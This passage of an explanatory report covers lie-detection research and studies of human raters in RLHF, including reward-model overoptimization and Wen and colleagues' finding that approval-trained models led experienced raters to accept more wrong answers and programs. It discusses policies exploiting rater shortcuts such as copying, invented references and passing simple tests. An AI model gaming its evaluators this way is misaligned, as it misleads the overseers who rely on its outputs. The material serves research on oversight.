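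The tape experiment is strong evidence that the probing effect can occur without speakers adapting their behaviour. It can't rule out that speakers adapt in live interviews, or that adapting adds to the effect, because the speakers on tape had no chance to respond to different questions. The editing may also have changed how viewers interpreted the same behaviour, since a speaker who calmly continues after an accusation may seem more honest than one who does so after a neutral request. In a separate test, viewers found the negative version slightly less realistic than the others, though still fairly realistic.

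### The defenders' reply

The two sides had already argued about this in *Human Communication Research* in 1996. Levine and McCornack criticized the adaptation explanation, the theory's defenders answered with *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction* (1996), and Levine and McCornack wrote a rejoinder. Five years later, they complained that researchers were still citing the explanation as established fact.

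Burgoon, Buller and Floyd's *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, published in the same 2001 journal issue as their tape experiment, offered new evidence from the other side of the debate. Friends or strangers alternated between lying and telling the truth, either in a two-way conversation or in a monologue. The researchers reasoned that conversation gives liars feedback and repeated chances to improve. Liars controlled their information, fluency and manner better in conversation than in monologue, and their partners detected deception less accurately.

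This supports the broader theory but doesn't show that adaptation explains the probing effect. The experiment compared conversation with monologue, not questioned speakers with unquestioned speakers who otherwise behaved the same. Conversation also increased rapport between strangers, which could make a receiver more trusting even if the liar's performance stayed the same. Burgoon, Buller and Floyd cite earlier findings that people judge a conversation partner more leniently than observers do.

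In a later exchange, researchers debated whether the share of lies predicts accuracy in live interviews as simply as the Park–Levine formula implies. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison* (2015) defended interpersonal deception theory, arguing in part that receivers' judgments rise and fall with how deceptive speakers' statements are at the time.

Both sides could be partly right, because liars may adapt to suspicion while receivers believe questioned speakers for another reason. Levine also says that the probing effect applies only to mere questioning, and that strategically chosen questions can improve accuracy.

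### An adapting liar and a trained model

Training an AI model on an evaluator's approval could also undo the benefit of a warning, though in a different way. This is an inference from how such training works, not a finding of the deception experiments.

A liar has to notice the receiver's suspicion before adjusting to it, and does so within one conversation. Levine also defines deception as misleading someone intentionally, knowingly or purposely. In reinforcement learning, a policy can adapt to a warned evaluator without any intent or information about the warning, because whatever the evaluator still accepts becomes more frequent over many updates.

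Suppose 80% of a policy's wrong answers rely on a confident tone and 20% on invented references, and a rater accepts 40% of each kind. After a warning, the rater accepts only 5% of those that rely on tone but still accepts 40% of those with invented references. The false acceptance rate on the existing wrong answers falls from 40% to 12%. If further training of the policy then shifts the mix until 90% of its wrong answers rely on invented references, the rate rises to 36.5%, even though the rater is as careful as before.

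A language model that can read an evaluator's objections during a conversation might also adjust immediately, as a liar would. The process above can happen without this, but it requires further training and a policy that sometimes produces wrong answers the warned rater accepts. The same training updates reinforce correct answers, so if the policy can produce enough of those, wrong answers may become rarer even while the rater accepts a larger share of the ones that remain.

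## Training people to detect lies by manner, by content and by evidence

Warning people to expect lies does not teach them how to recognize lies, which training is meant to do. Most courses teach people to look for signs in the speaker's manner, such as fidgeting or a higher voice. Some teach them to examine the story's content, such as its level of detail. A few teach interviewers to compare the story with facts they already know, and these courses have improved detection the most.

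### What the training studies found

Researchers usually test lie-detection training by asking trained and untrained people to judge the same recorded statements. Three meta-analyses have pooled these experiments. They express the benefit of training as the difference between the two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

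Frank and Feeley's 2003 meta-analysis of 20 comparisons from 11 published studies estimated the effect of training at 0.41. Driskell's 2012 meta-analysis of 16 published studies estimated it at 0.50. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies with 3,614 participants and estimated it at 0.33.

Hauch and colleagues think the earlier estimates were too high. Many experiments train several groups and compare each with the same untrained group, and the earlier meta-analyses treated those comparisons as independent. Driskell's meta-analysis also did not include 13 relevant studies, whose average effect was only 0.08. Unpublished studies showed a smaller benefit than published ones (0.20 against 0.37), although the training they tested also tended to differ in content.

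The benefit of training is modest in percentage terms. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reports that in Frank and Feeley's meta-analysis, untrained people were right 54% of the time and trained people 58%. Levine compares this to getting 12 answers out of 20 right instead of 11.

Training mostly improves judgments of lies. It raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55%, so people accepted 45% of lies instead of 51%, while accuracy on truths slipped from 58% to 56%. Hauch and colleagues found the same imbalance in the 11 studies that reported the two separately, with an effect of 0.42 on lies and 0.06 on truths. Levine suspects that training mostly makes people more cynical, which is probably part of the explanation. But cynicism alone should have lowered accuracy on truths by about as much as it raised accuracy on lies. Accuracy fell only two points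 on truths and rose six on lies, so people may also have become slightly better at telling the two apart.

The effect on truths also varied widely between studies. Training significantly improved accuracy on truths in six of the 11 studies and significantly reduced it in three. Much of this variation depends on what the course taught people to look for. Courses on the signs of lying had an effect of 0.55 on accuracy for lies and −0.05 for truths, while courses on the signs of honesty had an effect of 0.25 for lies and 0.78 for truths.

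A course can shift people's verdicts this way without teaching them anything useful. In 2009, Masip and colleagues taught some people worthless signs of lying and others worthless signs of honesty. The first group then judged many more statements to be lies than before, and the second judged many more to be true.

### Which signs are worth teaching

Hauch and colleagues also compared courses by subject.

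| What the course taught | Comparisons | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal signs, such as pitch and pauses | 4 | 0.03 |
| Feedback on whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Visible and vocal signs together | 10 | 0.21 |
| Visible signs, such as hand movements | 7 | 0.28 |
| Verbal content, such as detail and logical structure | 10 | 0.52 |

Feedback probably did so little because it told people whether they were right but not which signs to use. Courses on content did best, and on average their students became a little better at catching lies. Most of these courses taught signs of honesty, which may have made students more trusting, but more trust alone would have made them worse at catching lies. The estimate of their improvement at catching lies comes from only four studies, and the lower end of its margin of error is barely above zero.

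Courses that lasted 20 minutes or less, or consisted only of a lecture or video, had no effect on average, but courses with written instructions did have an effect. Two experiments tested training in the Reid Technique, an interrogation method popular in the United States that combines visible, vocal and verbal signs. The training made judges considerably worse in the experiment that used interviews about a mock crime (−0.67) and much better in the one that used interviews from real theft cases (1.26).

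That contrast fits a common objection to laboratory research, that liars with nothing to lose may show few signs of lying. Hauch and colleagues found some support for this. Courses on manner had almost no effect (0.01) when the speakers had no particular reason to succeed, but an effect of 0.45 when experimenters gave them a modest incentive. But the only such course tested on highly motivated speakers made its 20 participants less accurate, and across all types of course the speakers' motivation made no significant difference.

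### Bogus training

Differences between trained and untrained people can come from the skills a course teaches or from other effects of taking it, such as closer attention and greater suspicion. In 2005, Levine, Feeley and three colleagues added groups who received bogus training, much as drug trials give some patients a placebo.

In their first experiment, one group learned four signs that earlier research had linked to lying, and another learned four that research had found to be unrelated to it. The group taught the unrelated signs did better than people with no training, and the group taught the linked signs did worst. The researchers then coded the recordings to find out why. Three of the four linked signs did distinguish truths from lies, but in the opposite direction from what the group had been taught.

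The benefit of bogus training disappeared in a second experiment. In the last experiment, the researchers gave real training the best possible chance by teaching signs they knew distinguished the truths from the lies in the recordings participants would judge. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, people with bogus training 56% and people with real training 58%. Bogus training, which gave no useful information about lying, therefore produced six of the eight points gained with real training. Both kinds of training made people call more messages lies, and accuracy improved only on lies.

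This is strong evidence against crediting a training effect entirely to the signs taught, but it doesn't show that closer attention reliably helps. Hauch and colleagues pooled five studies of bogus training or bogus feedback and got an average effect of 0.15, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the last of the 2005 experiments, the average was 0.03. A course for people who rate AI outputs would need the same kind of control group before anyone could say its content had helped.

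### Why manner is a poor guide

People in many cultures believe that liars avoid eye contact. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which Levine summarizes, found that liars and truth-tellers differed by only 0.01 standard deviations in eye contact (32 studies) and 0.00 in smiling (27 studies). Liars' voices were slightly higher-pitched (0.21), and their accounts contained somewhat fewer details (0.30).

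Even these differences have shrunk as research has accumulated. A 1981 meta-analysis put the difference in pitch at 2.26, more than ten times the later figure. Yet individual experiments keep finding signs that help distinguish lies from truths. Hartwig and Bond calculated in 2014 that combining the signs measured in a typical study could correctly classify about 68% of its statements.

Levine's explanation is that the signs are real but vary with the speaker and the occasion. In the recordings from the first bogus-training experiment, the two speakers' truths and lies differed by 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations on the signs that distinguished truths from lies at all, while the speakers differed from each other by 0.41 to 2.72. A rule that fits one set of recordings may therefore mostly describe the people in it and so fail on others, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

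In a field experiment at international airports, Ormerod and Dando trained security agents for two weeks to judge passengers either by manner, looking for suspicious signs, or by content, questioning them and assessing what they said. Agents who looked for suspicious signs caught 3% of the mock passengers the researchers sent through, while those who questioned passengers caught about two-thirds. Catch rates alone don't measure how much better the second group told liars from honest passengers, because agents who stop more people also catch more liars. But if screeners can question only a small share of travellers at length, stopping more people is unlikely to be the main reason for such a large gap.

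### Judging the words alone

If manner distracts people from content, they should detect lies better when they can't see the speaker. In the confession study by Kassin and colleagues, people who only heard the confessions were better at telling true ones from false ones than people who also saw the speakers. Some other experiments found the same advantage for sound or text, while others found no difference between videos and transcripts.

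For *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) recorded 14 speakers, each describing one bad experience that had really happened to them and one that they had made up. Each of 246 participants judged whether eight of these accounts were true, using video, sound or text. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people who saw the video would be least accurate, but the format made no significant difference.

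The researchers also tested whether knowing which features of a story are informative helps people detect lies. Before judging anything, participants said whether liars show more or less of each of 17 verbal features, such as contradictions and sensory detail. On average, they were right about 5.5 of the 17. As a group, they recognized only two of the ten features that research supports, coherence and inconsistencies.

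Participants who knew more gave true stories slightly higher credibility ratings (a correlation of 0.14), but they did not give false stories lower ones. When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", their knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on either kind of story. An earlier study by Bogaard and Meijer found the same pattern in the ratings.

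Bogaard and colleagues' results don't contradict the better results from courses on content, because they didn't train anyone, and knowing that true stories tend to be more detailed is different from practising assessing detail. Still, the experiment suggests that hiding the speaker and giving judges a few facts about lying won't do much to reduce false acceptance.

### Signs that a liar can supply

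Another weakness of teaching people to look for detail and coherence is that liars can learn to provide them. In 2000, Aldert Vrij and two colleagues tested this with CBCA, the checklist of features associated with true accounts. They told some liars about the criteria beforehand, and raters using the checklist had trouble distinguishing those liars' statements from truthful ones.

Liars can learn to fake a sign of truthfulness unless it's hard to produce without telling the truth. An inventive liar can easily make up the colour of a car or a line of conversation. An AI model could learn to add such details in training without being told the criteria, as long as raters rewarded detail.

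Liars find it harder to match facts outside their statement because they may not know those facts. For instance, a liar can invent a convincing account of a journey but can't be sure it will match footage from a camera they never noticed.

### Strategic use of evidence

Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, developed this idea into an interviewing method called strategic use of evidence. Police officers often begin an interrogation by telling the suspect what evidence they have, and some interrogation manuals recommend this. Hartwig argued that it helps guilty suspects adjust their stories to fit the evidence.

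She first tested how well experienced detectives do without the method. Thirty Swedish officers, with an average of almost 22 years in the police, each interviewed a student who either had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers could ask anything they liked. They judged 56.7% of the suspects correctly, and the same share when they watched a colleague's interview on video. Neither result was significantly better than guessing.

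In her second experiment, she varied only whether the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start or the end of the interview. Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others ran an innocent errand there that required them to touch the briefcase. Witness reports and fingerprints therefore pointed to both groups and couldn't by themselves show who was guilty.

When interviewers disclosed the evidence at the start, guilty and innocent suspects mentioned it equally often and rarely contradicted it. When interviewers held it back until late in the interview, guilty suspects tended to leave out the briefcase or deny having been near it, which innocent suspects had little reason to do. Students with no training in detecting lies were right just over 60% of the time if they watched the late-disclosure interviews, compared with just under 43% for those who watched the early-disclosure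 interviews. Since neither group was trained, the difference must have come from when the interviewers disclosed the evidence.

For the third experiment, published in a journal in 2006, Hartwig and three colleagues trained interviewers to use the method themselves. Half of 82 police trainees took a course of about three hours, which told them nothing about how liars behave. It taught them to plan an interview in stages:

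1. The interviewer reads the case file and picks out the facts that a guilty person would want to hide.
2. The suspect gives a full account in their own words, without hearing any of the evidence.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions that bear on the evidence but don't reveal it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, the interviewer might ask whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like and where they drove it that day.
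4. The interviewer discloses the evidence only at the end, after the suspect has committed to a story.

Every trainee then interviewed one suspect and gave a verdict. The untrained interviewers had the same kind of case file but questioned the suspect however they chose.

| Interviewers | Correct on guilty suspects | Correct on innocent suspects | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.0% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
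| Trained | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |

False acceptance fell from 45% to about 14%, and false rejection from 43% to 15%. Discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 2.1. The training reduced both kinds of error by a wide margin, unlike most of the warnings and the courses on judging manner, so greater strictness can't explain the result.

Having evidence isn't enough to detect lies, since the untrained group had the same kind of information and still scored close to chance. The trained interviewers' questions led guilty suspects to contradict the evidence more often than untrained questioning did, while innocent suspects were equally consistent with it under both. Part of the improvement therefore came from drawing out statements that were easier to judge.

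Each group had 41 interviewers who gave one verdict each, so the gap is 35 correct verdicts against 23. The difference is large, but the sample is small and the crime was simple and staged. The method could also fail with an innocent suspect who panics and denies having been at the scene. Most of Hartwig's innocent suspects said their strategy was to tell the truth as it had happened, apparently trusting that their innocence would show. People who have been wrongly accused before might be more guarded.

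*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) supports the mechanism. In the experiments it covers, guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, especially when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually rather than early. According to the review, the small studies may have exaggerated some of these effects. More contradictions give an interviewer more signs of lying, but they don't guarantee verdicts as accurate as those in the 2006 experiment.

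In the early-disclosure interviews, liars knew what the interviewer knew and could make their stories fit, so the contradictions largely disappeared. The method depends on the suspect not knowing what the evidence is, so it could be much less effective against someone who has learned how such interviews go and what the police usually find.

### How people discover lies in everyday life

In 2002, Park, Levine and three colleagues studied how people had discovered lies outside the laboratory. According to Levine's summary, people discovered most lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that what they had heard was false. They caught very few at the time just by watching the speaker.

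This kind of study can cover only lies that people eventually discovered. It also can't show that manner is useless, because someone who correctly doubts a nervous speaker but never finds proof may not count the episode as a discovered lie. Still, the finding is consistent with the experiments, in which people who had only a speaker's manner to judge by seldom did much better than chance.

It also suggests that having to judge quickly puts evaluators at a disadvantage. In everyday life, the evidence that exposes a lie may turn up days or months later, from someone other than the liar. A rater who has a few minutes to approve or reject an AI model's answer can't wait for that, and has to look for the evidence or be given it with the answer.

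## Better-trained raters for summaries: OpenAI's experiments of 2019 and 2020

People who judge a summary can check it against the original text, but they may not do so carefully. In two projects, in 2019 and 2020, OpenAI trained language models to write summaries that people would approve of. In the first, raters rewarded summaries that copied from the original text. For the second, OpenAI selected, taught and monitored its raters much more closely, and the summaries improved. But the projects differed in many other ways, so rater training can't explain all of the improvement. It also didn't stop the reward model from failing when researchers trained a policy hard against it.

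### Why the 2019 raters rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Raters supplied by the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. The team trained a reward model on up to 60,000 of these choices. While training GPT-2, they kept collecting ratings of its latest summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times.

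The policy learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, although it usually skipped openings such as "hello". Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, choosing it over the policy's for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

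The researchers told raters to look for a summary that was useful, accurate and understandable on its own, and to mark down information that wasn't in the text. They gave no instructions about copying. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate, so raters who chose copied summaries were often right about accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

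Ziegler and colleagues didn't think this could explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suspected that some raters were taking a shortcut by mostly looking for copying, which is much quicker than working out whether a paraphrase is faithful and covers the main points. Copying is a fairly good sign that a summary is accurate but a poor sign that it covers what matters. The researchers inferred the shortcut from the raters' choices and from how easy copying is to check, so the evidence for it is indirect.

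Scale AI tested its raters by mixing in questions that trusted raters had already answered, and it removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the summaries in these questions came from the original model. As the policy changed, the test questions looked less like the real ones, so they were probably a worse test of how raters handled the new summaries. The reward model might also have learned from a poor rater's choices before Scale AI identified that person, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after training had finished.

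### How OpenAI trained its raters in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix this. The team, which included several of the same researchers, hired raters from a freelancing platform and two labelling companies and managed them as follows:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters and then wrote the instructions.
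2. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
3. In the main task, raters first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. They then compared the summaries and recorded on a nine-point scale which was better and how sure they were.
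4. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters and show them cases where they disagreed.
5. The researchers sometimes did the same comparisons to check the raters against their own judgement. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest raters.

The third step was meant to expose ambiguities that a rater might miss after reading the post. It probably also made the copying shortcut harder to use, because raters had to think about what someone who hadn't seen the original would learn from each summary.

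Raters and researchers agreed much more often than in 2019, but the raw percentages aren't comparable. Two people choosing at random will agree 25% of the time if there are four summaries and 50% of the time if there are two. A rough correction is to subtract the chance rate from the observed rate, then divide by 100% minus the chance rate.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019 (best of four) | 2020 (better of two) |
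|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 73% |
| Raters with researchers | 38% | 77% |
| Researchers with each other, corrected for chance | 48% | 46% |
| Raters with researchers, corrected for chance | 17% | 54% |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the task hadn't become much easier. The raters' agreement with them roughly tripled. The 2019 figure is uncertain because the main text of that paper gives 46%, not 38%, but even 46% is only 28% after correction. The 2020 figures leave out comparisons where someone had no preference. The 77% comes from one subset of the data, and agreement was about 73% across all the comparisons used to train the reward model.

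High agreement shows that raters had learned the researchers' standard, which could itself be wrong. The researchers often disagreed with each other at first, but after discussing a comparison they agreed about 95% of the time. Taking the majority view of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, from 72% for a single rater on the same comparisons.

### Better summaries, but many other changes

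People preferred the smaller 2020 policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times its size that had only imitated human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The larger policy's summaries received the top score of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 23% for human-written ones. Longer summaries accounted for part of the improvement, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

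These approval rates are much lower than the 96% that the copying policy achieved in 2019. Approval can't be used to compare the two projects, because the raters and the human-written summaries had changed as well. So had much else:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 type, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Main policy's starting point | General text only | Also trained to imitate human-written summaries |
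| When raters judged outputs | Continuously during training | In large batches between training runs |
| Choice given to raters | Best of four | Better of two |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Reddit posts, filtered for quality |
| Summary length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 55 to 75 | Under 48 |

Starting with imitation of human-written summaries could by itself explain much of the fall in copying. In 2019, the team also trained a policy this way, without better raters, and it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, while the policy trained without imitation did so 71% of the time. But only 11 of 30 checked summaries from the policy that started with imitation were accurate, and raters still preferred the copying policy's summaries for 80% of posts.

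Summaries that no model wrote give a better idea of what rater training achieved, because a more capable model can't explain a change in their ratings. The 2019 raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary for 97% of posts. In 2020, simple extracts of this kind did badly. Stiennon and colleagues published three randomly chosen examples in which raters gave a post's first two sentences 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3, 1 and 2 overall. These raters could see that a copied summary was accurate and still judge it poor. Other differences may have contributed to the change, since the filtered dataset had better human-written summaries for comparison and the rating scale was different.

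The 2020 raters still preferred a news article's first three sentences to its published summary, giving them average scores of 6.23 and 5.54. In the 20 comparisons that most favored the opening sentences, the researchers found that 13 of the published summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. The 2019 raters' preference for copied news text was probably partly reasonable too.

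When the team, after collecting the ratings, left out those from people who agreed less with the researchers, the reward model became no more accurate, and removing low-confidence verdicts made it worse. All these raters had already passed the initial training, so these results are little evidence about untrained people. The project never trained a second reward model on untrained people's ratings, which would have shown directly how much the training contributed.

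### Training harder against a frozen reward model

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) then tested how far they could optimize a policy for the reward model's score before its summaries got worse. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. The team trained policies with different penalties against an earlier version of its reward model and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries.

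Raters liked the summaries more after the summarization model had been trained a little against the reward model. With more training, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell. At a KL divergence of 250, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a misspelled plea for a change of policy.

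The trained raters rejected these summaries, but they saw them only after the policy's training was over, because a frozen reward model had been scoring its outputs until then. Only about 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons used to train the reward model included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy's KL divergence was just 1.8. The reward model was therefore scoring summaries with almost no data on how raters would judge text so far from its training examples.

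Some of the reward model's errors may have developed from smaller ones. The team tested a later reward model of the same size on stories whose authors weren't asking for advice, and it usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end. Many of the garbled summaries also ended with pleas for help.

The final 2020 policies weren't optimized nearly as far. Their reward models had been trained on about 12,000 comparisons that included outputs of policies trained against the earlier version, at KL divergences of up to 19. The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, so they stayed roughly within the range that raters had already covered.

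Even perfectly consistent raters wouldn't remove the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs and always chose the one with the higher true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, froze them and trained policies against them. The true score still rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

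true score gained = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures the early gain and β measures how strongly further training erodes it. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.3, the score peaks at a d of about 10, with a gain of 3.1. If β is 0.25, it peaks at about 20, with a gain of 5.0. A somewhat better reward model can therefore allow much more training before the score peaks, but the score will still peak as long as β is above zero.

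Gao and colleagues also show that under simple assumptions, purely random errors in the reward model would make the true score rise more slowly than predicted but never fall. The score did fall, which suggests that some of the errors were systematic. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the experiments didn't produce an explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use them to work out how many ratings would be enough. The "true" score also came from a model, so the effect could be larger or smaller with real people.

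Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit a fixed set of comparisons, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

### What fresh ratings add

A developer can reduce these errors by showing raters the policy's new outputs and retraining the reward model on their judgments. The AI company Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters talked to the latest policies and chose between two replies at each turn. The team added these choices to the existing data, trained a new reward model and used it to train a new policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected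 22,000 comparisons.

To test whether the newer ratings helped, the team compared two training runs with the same settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of outputs that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 from the weekly policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weekly ratings and how much from the outputs picked by the reward model. It also measured what raters preferred, not whether the replies were correct.

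Even with fresh ratings, the reward model overestimated how much raters would like the later policies, partly because the test conversations differed from those used in training. Better outputs were also harder to tell apart. The reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time for the original model's outputs and 67% for the weekly policies' outputs. Similarly, the trained raters of 2020 agreed with each other about 71% of the time on summaries from the larger imitation model and 60% on summaries from the larger trained policy, although the second figure has a wide margin of error.

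Fresh ratings also can't correct the raters' own mistakes. Bai and colleagues selected raters mainly by spot-checking their writing, and the raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The team had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. If raters approve of dead links every week, each new reward model will learn to reward them. Something similar had happened in the 2019 summarization project, where raters judged the policy's newest summaries throughout training, but the policy still learned their preference for copied sentences.

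## Paid and practised raters facing a model trained for approval

Training a model for approval can also make raters err more often. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained this way than before, even though they were experienced, had practised the task and earned more for correct verdicts. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that, in one of the two tasks, the model could learn little from the training except how to persuade. The raters' mistakes are well documented, but the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed.

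### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

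In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

The team started from two small open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters, and first taught them to imitate example answers. It then trained them by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

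- The task-specific reward model, for reading comprehension, learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers that came with an argument by a person or by GPT-4.
- The general reward model, also for reading comprehension, learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' replies.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

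The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so it designed a reward that imitated how raters tested programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The resulting reward, based on two simple tests, correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). Passing a couple of simple tests therefore seems to have been a better way to win a rater's approval than being correct.

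The raters judged outputs only from before and after training. During training, stand-in rewards took their place, so the policy could learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses only if those rewards shared them.

### Practice, time limits and pay

For reading comprehension, the team hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelancing site Upwork. Each practised on ten arguments. The team then dropped raters with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For programming, it hired 20 students who knew Python, had them practise on ten programs and kept 10. Some of those it dropped had apparently submitted ChatGPT's verdicts as their own, and some had written faulty tests and blamed the program.

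Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. They rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

The team paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Pay for judging programs also depended on confidence:

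| Verdict on a program | Stated confidence | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | $9 |
| Correct | 75% | $4 |
| Unsure | 50% | $2 |
| Wrong | 75% | $2 |
| Wrong | 100% | $1 |

A rater who had no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting uncertainty. The stated confidence levels therefore mean little, and Wen and colleagues advise against treating them as true probabilities. But accepting a wrong program cost a rater as much as rejecting a correct one, so the pay gave raters no reason to favour accepting or rejecting.

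All the raters had the same kind of practice and pay, so the experiment can't show whether either helped. Wen and colleagues also didn't test a warning. Raters knew that outputs could be wrong, since their job was to check them, but the experiment didn't compare two groups of raters, one told that the model might have learned to mislead people and one not.

### Verdicts before and after training

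The team sampled 250 questions for each of the three training runs and collected verdicts on both models' outputs. It calculated false acceptance only on questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per run, so a change in which questions the model got wrong can't explain the results. "Before" and "after" mean before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
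|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any run. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

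Higher approval could mean that raters had simply become more lenient, but the first three rows suggest otherwise. False acceptances raise approval and false rejections lower it, so if correctness stayed level:

change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in mistakes + change in approval) / 2

change in right outputs rejected = (change in mistakes − change in approval) / 2

For programming, mistakes rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3. Raters therefore accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and rejected about as many right ones as before. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones. With the general reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 1 fewer right answer. A two-point change in correctness would alter each of these figures by only one point. The raters mostly became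 worse at telling right from wrong, because if they had just become more lenient, they would have rejected clearly fewer right outputs.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change. Both reading runs began with the same model, but its false acceptance rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, presumably because the rates were measured on different sets of questions.

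Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more mistakes about the trained model, so a few gullible raters don't account for the result either. All three increases were statistically significant, though only just for programming (p = 0.049), where there were ten raters. Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

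Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. On the reading questions, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. On programs, raters' confidence better matched whether the code was correct. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make wrong answers more convincing, and flaws in the stand-in rewards probably caused the larger rise in false acceptance.

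### How the wrong answers convinced people

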